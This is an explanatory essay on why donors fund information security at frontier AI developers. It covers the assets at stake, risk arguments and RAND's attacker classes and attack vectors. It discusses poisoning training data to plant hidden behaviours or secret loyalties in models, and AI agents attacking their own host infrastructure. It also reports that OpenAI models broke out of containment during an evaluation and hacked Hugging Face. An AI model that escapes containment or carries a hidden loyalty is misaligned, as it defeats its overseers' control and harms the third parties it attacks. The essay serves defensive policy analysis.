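# Philanthropic funding of information security at frontier AI developers

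## What frontier AI developers have to protect

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They hold files, techniques and machines that rivals, criminals and foreign governments have reason to copy or damage. Information security is the work of keeping unauthorised people or programs from reading, altering or disabling information and the systems that hold it. The developers have their own security teams, and some philanthropic donors who aim to reduce catastrophic risks from AI pay for further work, such as new protective hardware and studies of how thieves might get in.

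### Making and serving a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program built from layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which the model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides development into stages. Staff first collect and clean a vast body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines this base model, partly with examples from a particular field and partly with rewards for good outputs. Engineers connect the model to filters, tools and a chat window, and the developer deploys the system to customers or only to its own staff.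 Running the trained model to answer a request is called inference. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

This spending produces the model's weights, stored in one or more files. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes weights as sequences of numbers that embody the algorithms, data and computing power behind them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer can encrypt the file in storage but has to decrypt it to run the model, and most of the difficulty of protecting it starts there. Weights are of little use offline, unlike cryptocurrency or the master keys of the bodies that vouch for secure websites, which can be kept without an internet connection. Customers have to reach the machines that hold the weights, and researchers have to load the weights onto other machines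 to develop the next model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, lists five environments in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. A training cluster holds constantly changing weights, along with copies saved at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. It is a large target, but it is fairly uniform and the developer controls its configuration closely. Inference is less uniform. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, notes that the same unchanged file serves millions of requests from rented chips and shared data centres in many places. This puts the cloud company's employees within reach of the weights, and OpenAI counts rogue cloud engineers and data-centre technicians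 among the people its safeguards must stop.

A developer gives up even more control when its model runs on another organisation's premises. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. That network is presumably secure, but OpenAI does not control access to it.

Staff laptops ought to contain no weights at all, and RAND makes storage on servers alone a requirement of the second of its five levels of protection. Laptops matter all the same, since staff use them to log in to the servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which proposes a check on the data leaving an inference server, expressly sets aside two other ways out: an upload through a developer's laptop and the theft of the device that holds the model. (Exfiltration is the movement of data out of a protected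 system without permission.)

### The assets

Model weights come first on most lists because a thief can use a copy immediately. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that cost but needs computing power for inference, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but may be able to infer it from the weights. The thief can then retrain the model as desired and run it without the developer's monitoring. An attacker who can write to the weights file could delete it or replace it with a doctored version that behaves normally until it meets a certain cue. Every customer would then be using the doctored version.

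Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on model weights, sorts them by the stage at which they apply. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data, improve training itself. Others improve a model after its main training. The best known of these is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. A third group makes a finished model cheaper to run or gets better answers out of it. With such gains, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023.

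A stolen insight improves every model the thief trains from then on, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge some insights more valuable than any single set of weights, even though an insight does not come with a working model. They add that a training recipe helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without these would have to sell the recipe or use it to close some narrower gap. Techniques for use after training are an exception, since a small team with few resources can apply many of them to a model that is already public. An intruder could also mislead researchers by falsifying the document or experimental result that records an insight, but this would be a slow and uncertain kind of sabotage.

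Training code and training data overlap with the insights but are distinct from them. Code puts a method into a form that runs, so stealing it saves a thief much of the engineering. Developers scrape much of their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, as RAND notes, and so never had exclusive control of it. A rival would want the selection and cleaning. Both code and data are attractive to a saboteur, because a few altered lines of code can corrupt a long training run and poisoned data can teach a model a hidden behaviour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack that combines theft and sabotage, in which an adversary poisons the data so that the deployed model leaks the developer's secrets when triggered.

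Developers also have to protect the weights of unreleased models. Stealing them would give the thief abilities that nobody outside the company yet has, possibly before the developer has finished testing the model or building safeguards for it. Developers may also use a model internally before they release it, so tampering at this stage would affect the company's own staff first and the public later. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI has built special controls for unreleased model weights.

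Developers also have to protect the integrity of the training process, which means ensuring that the data, code, reward signals and tests are the ones they intended. An attacker who copies the records of a training run gains insights, but tampering with the run is worse. A small change to how outputs are rewarded would push the weights in a direction the developer did not choose, and the developer might release the model without noticing. Integrity gets less attention than theft. RAND's study of weights leaves integrity and availability outside its scope, and its sequel on insights covers them only where they affect secrecy. This omission is deliberate and does not reflect a consensus that sabotage is a minor problem. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's tasks by importance. The experts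 ranked a national strategy for deterring states from the "theft or sabotage of critical AI assets" first.

### Weights can stay in one place, insights cannot

The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so stealing them is easier to notice or block than stealing a short document. Few people need to read the whole file, because most uses of a model require only its answers. The developer can therefore put the weights behind an interface that returns only answers, keep copies on a limited number of machines, and monitor what leaves them. This traffic is fairly predictable because it is largely text. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that users expect to make an enormous number of requests every day, so a great deal of data leaves legitimately, which helps the attacker.

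Insights can take up little space, and they are found in source code, design documents, chat messages, management slides and the memories of researchers, some of whom will leave for a competitor. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in 2025 observed that an idea as consequential as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A large engineering pipeline is harder to steal than a trick that can be explained in two sentences, but an insight's value seems to have little to do with its size. Outsiders can work out some insights by watching how a product behaves. Internal AI tools are a newer source of leaks, because a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material from projects they don't have permission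 to see.

Weights are kept in a known place, so protecting them is largely an engineering problem. Protecting insights depends on compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This hinders research, because researchers make progress by combining ideas from different projects. At the strictest levels of security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee limits on travel and an end to remote work.

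A developer cannot treat its weights and its insights as wholly separate assets. Weights reveal some of the methods that produced them, though not everything, so a company that wants to keep its insights has to protect its weights first. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. Fortune (2025) reported that the company still guarded the architecture, training data and methods of its most advanced models. Once weights are public, there is no point in securing any copy of them, but the know-how behind the next model may still be worth a great deal.

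### Three meanings of "AI security"

The term "AI security" has broadened over the past decade. Early researchers used it mainly for adversarial machine learning, such as the study of doctored images that cause a classifier to misidentify an object. Gekker and colleagues now apply it to most of the overlap between AI and cybersecurity, and people use it in this broader sense for at least three different problems.

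Protecting AI systems means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from the assets described above. Stopping misuse means preventing people, including the developer's paying customers, from using AI models to break into other people's computers, such as those of a hospital or bank. Containment means preventing AI agents from doing things their operators have not authorised. Agents are systems that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

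Donors who fund information security at frontier developers are paying to protect AI systems. The wider fight against AI-assisted hacking is a separate cause, with its own specialists and victims. Containing AI agents concerns these donors when an agent threatens the company that built it. An agent that writes code on a developer's servers is in roughly the position of an employee with a login, and might be able to copy weights out, read confidential research or interfere with a training run. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues placed the study of how an AI system could attack its own host infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities in the field. Some defences work against both human thieves and agents. A cap on how much data can leave a server, for example, works even if the developer doesn't know which of them is responsible.

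### What a grant is

A philanthropic grant is money that a donor, often a charitable foundation, gives for a stated purpose without asking for repayment, a share of ownership or a product for its own use. The recipient may be a university, a nonprofit, an individual or sometimes a company, and normally has to spend the money on that purpose and report on what it did. For example, gifts from RAND's supporters paid for its study on weights, while its study on insights drew on gifts, grants and RAND's own income. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they can still influence which questions get studied.

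Managers spend a company's security budget on its own defence, with full knowledge of its networks and the power to order staff to comply. They also have to justify the spending against other uses of the money, which is hard when a measure mainly benefits the public or competitors. A donor can pay for such a measure, for example a published standard, but cannot see the company's networks or give its staff orders.

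Under a government contract, a public agency buys specified work and can insist on getting it. Governments can also provide things that no foundation can, including classified intelligence about attackers and official vetting of personnel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the highest levels of protection may require state help.

Investors, finally, expect a return. Irregular, which tests and audits security for AI laboratories and governments, is the kind of business that investors own. *AI Security Priorities*, which Irregular employees helped to write, discloses that two of them hold equity in the firm and that the firm could profit if others follow the paper's recommendations. A grantmaker has no such stake, and can therefore support work that has no paying customers. But the grantmaker then loses a useful test, since a lack of buyers may mean that nobody will use the product.

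Companies also give grants, so a grant is not necessarily philanthropic. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, for example, funds outside researchers who apply AI to cyber defence, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the results. A philanthropic donor is outside the company and can pay for a study, a prototype or a training course, but the developer decides whether to adopt the results.

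## Why theft or sabotage of a frontier model could be catastrophic

Donors who fund security at AI developers worry that theft of a model could cause harm far beyond the developer's commercial loss. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who were working on global catastrophic risks at the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave an early account of this harm in a 2019 post urging people with similar concerns to consider careers in information security. They expected states and other attackers to target leading AI projects with growing skill and money. If the attackers succeeded, a malicious or incautious actor might be the first to deploy transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, who would then deploy in haste, leaving too little time for robustness checks and for alignment research,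 the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

The post makes this case in one paragraph. Zabel and Muehlhauser called it a common view among people who had studied the subject for several years, but acknowledged much disagreement about the details and the relative size of the risks. The argument has since grown to include several more claims. A thief could remove a model's safeguards, and a developer that slows down for safety could suddenly lose its lead if its model is stolen. A tampered model might secretly serve whoever tampered with it, and states may be unable to agree on limits if weights can be taken from inspected sites. Each claim holds only under certain conditions, and the events of 2025 and 2026 support some better than others.

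### The model in worse hands

Theft puts a frontier model in worse hands only if the thief is more hostile or more careless than the company that built it, has enough chips to run it, and gets it while it is still more capable than the models others have.

What a thief could do with a stolen frontier model depends partly on how many chips it has. In July 2026 a leak exposed remarks that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had made to his investors. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, he said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. A company in his position has a lot to gain from stealing a model that is already trained, but its shortage of chips would also limit what it could do with the model. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the article, notes that OpenAI planned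 to run an automated AI research "intern" on about eight times the effective computing power that DeepSeek has in total. A rival with DeepSeek's computing power that stole the intern could run only a fraction as many copies. A criminal group that wants help writing attack software needs far less computing power, since a few copies may be enough.

Zabel and Muehlhauser feared that a thief might deploy a stolen model before its developer did. This concern applies more to an unreleased model than to one already on sale, although someone who steals a released model may still be the first to use it without restrictions.

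Whether a thief would be less careful than the developer is harder to settle. Hashim considers the safety practices of Chinese companies much worse than those of American ones, and adds that Chinese companies tend, for now, to publish their weights. But in early July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of containment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the developer that loses a model may not be very careful either. The argument requires only that the thief be less careful, which is most plausible for criminals and for anyone who takes the weights without the developer's test results and experience.

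### Removing the safeguards

A thief who runs a stolen model on other machines avoids the developer's filters and monitoring, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The copy is then much like an open-weight model. Shivam explains in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that a developer cannot recall published weights, or monitor or restrict their use. The public may not even know that a stolen copy exists.

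The danger from theft depends on what the model can do and how much harm its safeguards were preventing. Most of the recent evidence concerns hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The model turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Shivam describes two further cases. The security company Sysdig documented what it called the first known ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end, and Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its Claude model for espionage with limited human direction. Anthropic could observe the group because the group used Anthropic's own service, but it could not have observed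 the use of a stolen copy.

These crimes are serious but fall far short of a global catastrophe. The case for catastrophic risk depends on extrapolating from them to stronger models, including ones that could help with biological weapons. GLM-5.3 also shows that attackers can already get considerable hacking ability without stealing a model.

### Theft and the race

Theft of a model worsens a race if the leader loses some of its lead, or believes it has, and responds by cutting its safety work short. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, China steals a model called Agent-2 from the leading American developer, and the rivalry between the two countries intensifies while attempts to align the models grow more tenuous. The scenario helps readers imagine how such events could unfold, but it isn't evidence that they are likely.

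A milder version of this happened in July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which still lagged the American frontier but was a sign that China might be catching up. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, alleged that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, copying some of the other model's abilities without obtaining its weights. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. In November a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

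Suspicions of copying can evidently sour relations between the two countries, and a proven theft of weights would presumably sour them more. But the American government responded with trade measures. The 2019 argument depends on developers shortening their tests under pressure, and the K3 affair provides no direct evidence that they do.

### A developer that slows down

Suppose a developer finds a problem in its newest model and wants to spend six months working on it. If its nearest rival is a year behind, the developer can take that time and still be ahead. If the rival steals the model, the developer loses its lead and has to choose between resuming at full speed and letting someone else go first.

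*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how agreements to restrain AI might be verified and how long they might last, contains a simple model of the problem. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) a leader slows down under a common rule and a follower does not. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction, δ, of the capability gap each month. Diffusion alone can be fast. If the leader stopped altogether and the follower did no research of its own, a δ of 10 per cent would close half the gap in under seven months. If both kept up research at steady speeds, the gap would settle at the difference between their monthly progress divided by δ, so halving δ would double the lead. (The paper's own version is more complicated, because research speeds up as capability grows.)

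Information security lowers δ to the extent that diffusion happens through theft and leaks. Theft of weights is also more abrupt than diffusion, since it closes most of the gap at once. The gap may then reopen if the thief lacks the insights needed to build the next model, so a lasting lead depends on protecting both the weights and those insights. In *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, Romeo Dean accordingly rates the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately.

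In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower could cause a catastrophe independently of the leader, because it observes no limit on its pace and has to rely on its own safety knowledge. The scenario assumes the differences in safety between leader and follower, so the model shows how the danger would arise but not how large it is.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if strict export controls on chips and very strong security around weights preserved the American lead, the United States could govern frontier development through domestic regulation alone. At least in the short term, it would not have to fear that development was continuing elsewhere. This is probably the most ambitious claim anyone makes for weight security. It holds only while rivals can't reach the frontier on their own, and only if the government then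 regulates.

### A tampered model

Sabotage can do harm even if no one steals a copy of the model. An attacker who tampers with the training or the weights might give the model a hidden loyalty, so that it favours the attacker when the stakes are high. The danger grows as people entrust more work to the model. An army might use it to plan operations, and a developer might use it to write and check the code for its successor, which could then inherit the loyalty.

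The attacker would need to change the training process in a way that survives later training and escapes the developer's tests. Evidence on each point is indirect. It is well established that training data can steer a model's political behaviour, and developers do this on purpose. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid certain subjects. A developer may also be unsure what its data contain. Shivam mentions reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes identified itself as Qwen, Alibaba's model, in Chinese-language tests. Some people claimed this was because Anthropic's training data included Qwen's outputs, which Anthropic did not confirm. If they are right, material from a rival could enter a frontier model by accident, and a saboteur could try to insert material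 deliberately.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI on another possible route to sabotage. American developers depend on hardware parts from China, which could provide back doors. No outsider is known to have planted a secret loyalty in a frontier model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful attempt would be designed to stay hidden, but the risk is still more speculative than those that depend on theft.

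### Agreements between states

Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested in 2019 that safe deployment might require trust between AI projects and states, and that cryptography might help each side prove what it was doing. Scher and Thiergart examine the problem in detail. A treaty that limits how states use AI is hard to enforce unless inspectors know about every running copy of a model. One promising approach is to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitor that data centre closely. A stolen copy would run outside the inspectors' view, even if the country it was stolen from was complying fully.

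Inspection also depends on security. To check that a data centre has done only the work it declared, inspectors could rerun some of that work in a facility that both sides trust. No government would agree to this if the facility might leak its models to the other side. Scher and Thiergart therefore list protection of weights among the mechanisms whose development must start early. They also say the vast majority of the verification methods they discuss need years of research before anyone could use them.

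This assumes governments want an agreement. The quarrel over Kimi K3 suggests how little the United States and China trust each other on copying. Their distrust makes a treaty less likely, but any treaty they signed would depend more on verification.

### Rivals may catch up without stealing

Protecting a frontier model's weights achieves little if rivals can soon match the model by other means. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at around three months.

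Other measures give longer lags. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. It also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the May 2026 estimate of four months, the lag would be nearly eight. Benchmarks can also hide a gap because scores have a ceiling. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a theoretical model in which cheap and expensive systems converge on common performance measures simply because both end up near the top of the scale.

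Some of this catching up may come from distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, makes the most detailed accusation. It attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with over 13 million from MiniMax alone. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that operators associated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges, and by September it was reporting nearly 200 million from several Chinese developers. Alibaba denied the June allegation. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in its architecture. China's commerce ministry replied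 that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News' *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*.

Several observers doubt that distillation explains much of China's progress. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, examines Anthropic's February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he would not call this material crucial. The best models now owe much to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, and a company has to do most of that training with its own model's attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that outputs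 from frontier models are a useful starting point for training but far from the main driver of progress in China.

Anson Ho rates distillation somewhat more highly. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), he considers companies with a tenth of the computing power of their frontier rivals and tentatively guesses that distillation reduces this disadvantage several-fold but does not remove it. Distilled models also lose some of the original model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, while the largest of four smaller models distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent and the smallest 33.8. The loss may be greater in long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that learning by imitation is known to degrade badly over many steps, and that the internal reasoning of frontier models would be the most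 valuable thing to copy.

Lambert thinks that blocking distillation completely is almost impossible. Tom Uren is equally pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), and the technology editor quoted in Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* would rather see countries harden their own defences. Developers may still be able to slow distillation. In November 2026, people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had delayed Z.ai's next flagship model and slowed Moonshot's work. One of them said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relies on anonymous sources, and the new chip rule makes it hard to tell how much of the slowdown the safeguards caused. Kyle Chan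 of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the distillation measures to affect updates to existing models first, and limits on computing power to have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships.

Theft gives a rival the whole model, possibly one that nobody outside the company has seen, whereas distillation yields only an imitation of a model the developer already lets people use. Rivals therefore have more to gain from theft as developers get better at blocking distillation or keep their best models for selected customers. The short lag before open-weight models catch up still limits what protecting any one model can achieve. If an open-weight model with the same abilities appears half a year later, a theft has brought the danger forward by half a year. That might be long enough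 for software companies to repair flaws or for a developer to finish its tests, and it would matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. The short lag therefore most weakens the concern about misuse of models already on sale. It barely affects the case for guarding against sabotage, since a competitor's progress doesn't protect anyone from a corrupted model.

### Concentration of power

Strong security keeps a powerful technology in the hands of the few companies that built it, or of the state that guards them. The best-known critics of concentration in AI have focused on open-weight models rather than security at developers. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in which signatories including Microsoft, Meta and IBM argued that open weights stop the gains from AI concentrating in a few businesses. Huang also warned that a world with a single model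 would have "one single point of attack". The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called the leading closed developers a duopoly and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Huang has a commercial interest, and said himself that free AI should be good for chips, but the practical case for openness does not depend on his motives. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, closed AI services reportedly could not tell its investigators from the attackers and blocked part of their work. The company used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

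A developer can guard its own weights without stopping anyone else from training or publishing a model. Theft is also a poor way to spread power, because it would probably benefit an intelligence service or a criminal group with no intention of sharing. Protection against tampering may even limit the concentration of power, since controls that stop a spy from planting a hidden loyalty in a model would also obstruct an executive who tried it.

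The doubt applies more strongly to proposals that involve the state. Arnold wants high-risk models to count as state secrets, with government-audited data centres and vetted staff. In the future where Scher and Thiergart think domestic regulation would be enough, the American government controls frontier AI. Other countries, and Americans who distrust their government, would then need some assurance about how it used that control, which better security cannot provide.

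### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

The public learns much about AI companies from people who have worked there. In July 2026, for example, Alex Turner wrote in Transformer about leaving Google DeepMind over its agreement with the Pentagon. Measures against spies tend to make such people more cautious. Arnold's plan for high-risk models includes security clearances, continuous training and programmes that teach staff to watch for insider threats. Employees under these rules may find it hard to tell a legitimate disclosure from a leak, and managers may be tempted to obscure the difference.

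This would also weaken one of the arguments for security. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective ways of checking compliance with an international agreement, and to apply to a wide range of claims. If a developer protects its weights by frightening employees into silence, violations of such an agreement become harder to detect.

Arnold has written books about whistleblowing and the harms of government secrecy, but he still thinks transparency is insufficient. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that the law require developers to disclose their safety evaluations and plans for reducing risks. Arnold replied that such disclosure does nothing to keep out a foreign intelligence service. For models of intermediate risk, he proposes mandatory transparency about safety and enforced secrecy for weights and new algorithms. The Frontier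 Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, also provides for scrutiny without publication of the weights. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, the larger ones would undergo yearly independent audits, and the largest would answer to verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

Outsiders can test a model thoroughly by sending it questions, so keeping its weights secret hinders them relatively little. Secrecy about training methods hinders them more, because someone who wants to know whether a model might have acquired a hidden goal needs to know how the developer trained it. Security programmes that also cover algorithmic insights therefore need a protected channel through which staff can report concerns and auditors can see the methods.

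### A secure lead as a reason to race

Security may also make a lead more valuable. A developer that expects rivals to copy its work within months gains only a little from getting ahead. If its lead will last, it has more to gain and is more tempted to race. Hashim reasons the same way about computing power. He writes that a short-term advantage could become permanent if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and he takes this as a reason to deny China chips. Arnold warns that China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it developed advanced AI first. A government that reads the same warning about its rival has reason to speed up its own AI development, or to turn from theft to sabotage.

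This objection has no prominent advocate in the debate over security at AI developers. The closest parallel is the standard argument against export controls, that they hasten China's efforts to make its own chips. Hashim concedes that this is certainly true but expects those efforts to take years. Moonshot's position in late 2026 fits both points. It planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and it expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. If the parallel holds, a rival that can no longer steal models would put more money into its own research and still fall further behind for some time.

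Poor security also encourages racing. A leader that expects its work to be stolen has little reason to pause, because a pause only gives the thief more time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a smaller δ would let the leader go more slowly for longer before the follower caught up, but there a common rule sets the leader's pace. Without such a rule, a developer with a well-protected lead could just as easily use that lead to move faster.

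## Who the attackers are and how they could get in

A defence that keeps a hobbyist out of a frontier developer's servers may hardly delay a foreign intelligence service, so a security team has to decide whom it is trying to keep out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a common vocabulary for that decision. It ranks attackers by their resources, lists the routes they could take to a model's weights, and estimates which attackers could manage which routes. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in national security.

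### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls its ranking operational capacity and divides it into five classes, OC1 to OC5.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
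| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
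| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in several. A skilled criminal group's operation counts as OC2 when it tries many targets at once with little effort on each. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer faces OC4 or OC5 therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants its model, and that may change as models become more capable.

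The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Insiders, people with legitimate access who steal, leak or sabotage, fit awkwardly into OC3 because an employee may have no hacking skill or budget but already has the access that outsiders spend months trying to get. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

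States can also do more than their budgets suggest. A state that already owns a tool for breaking into a popular web browser can use it again at little extra cost. A company that estimates an attacker would have to pay $500,000 for such a tool might wrongly conclude that few would bother. According to RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

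### Thirty-eight ways in

An attack vector is a route an attacker can take to reach a target. RAND (2024) lists 38 distinct vectors in nine categories. RAND included a vector if it had evidence that someone had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. Most of the vectors are ordinary hacking and espionage methods, and a real theft would usually combine several.

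To run unauthorised code, an attacker exploits a flaw in software. If the software's maker has already fixed the flaw, the attacker looks for victims who have not installed the fix. Flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about are called zero-days. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. The intruder then recorded the employee's keystrokes and used the captured password to reach the company's sensitive material. Using a stolen password this way belongs to a separate category, compromising existing credentials, in which an attacker logs in as someone else. Attackers can steal a password, guess it, find it in published code or trick its owner into giving it away. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber using only deceptive messages tailored to their recipients.

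More capable attackers can undermine the encryption and identity checks that control access. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Attackers can also avoid the main defences by finding a badly configured server or a forgotten copy of the data. Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023, including backups of employees' computers, because a digital key gave more access than intended. AI developers run a similar risk with checkpoints left over from a training run, or with a copy of the weights that a researcher meant to keep only briefly.

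Five attack vectors are specific to AI. They include distillation and working out a model's weights from its answers, which the experts rated anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Others target the software used to build and run models, much of which is new and less well tested than other infrastructure. Attackers have exploited flaws in Ray, a tool that many leading AI companies use, to reach sensitive data and steal computing power for mining cryptocurrency.

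RAND's category of "nontrivial access to data or networks" covers wiretaps, the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off, and ways into computers with no internet connection. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malicious software that had reached such computers on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Physical access ranges from picking up an unattended laptop to seizing a data centre with soldiers, as the army did across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

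In a supply-chain attack, the intruder reaches an organization through a company that serves it. The thieves who took the financial details of 110 million customers of the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and ventilation contractor. The last category, human intelligence, means bribing, threatening or persuading people, or placing an agent among them. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade.

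### How the odds change with the attacker

RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector, and reported their answers on a five-point scale. The table below shows the probabilities that some of these scores represent.

| Attack vector | OC3 (criminal syndicate or insider) | OC5 (top-priority state operation) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | Over 80% | Over 80% |
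| Compromising outside code that the developer uses | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Having many zero-days at hand | 20–40% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a network with no internet connection | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Defeating locks, cameras and alarms | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Training an agent to get hired | Up to 20% | Over 80% |
| Armed break-in | Up to 20% | 60–80% |
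| Military takeover | Up to 20% | 20–40% |

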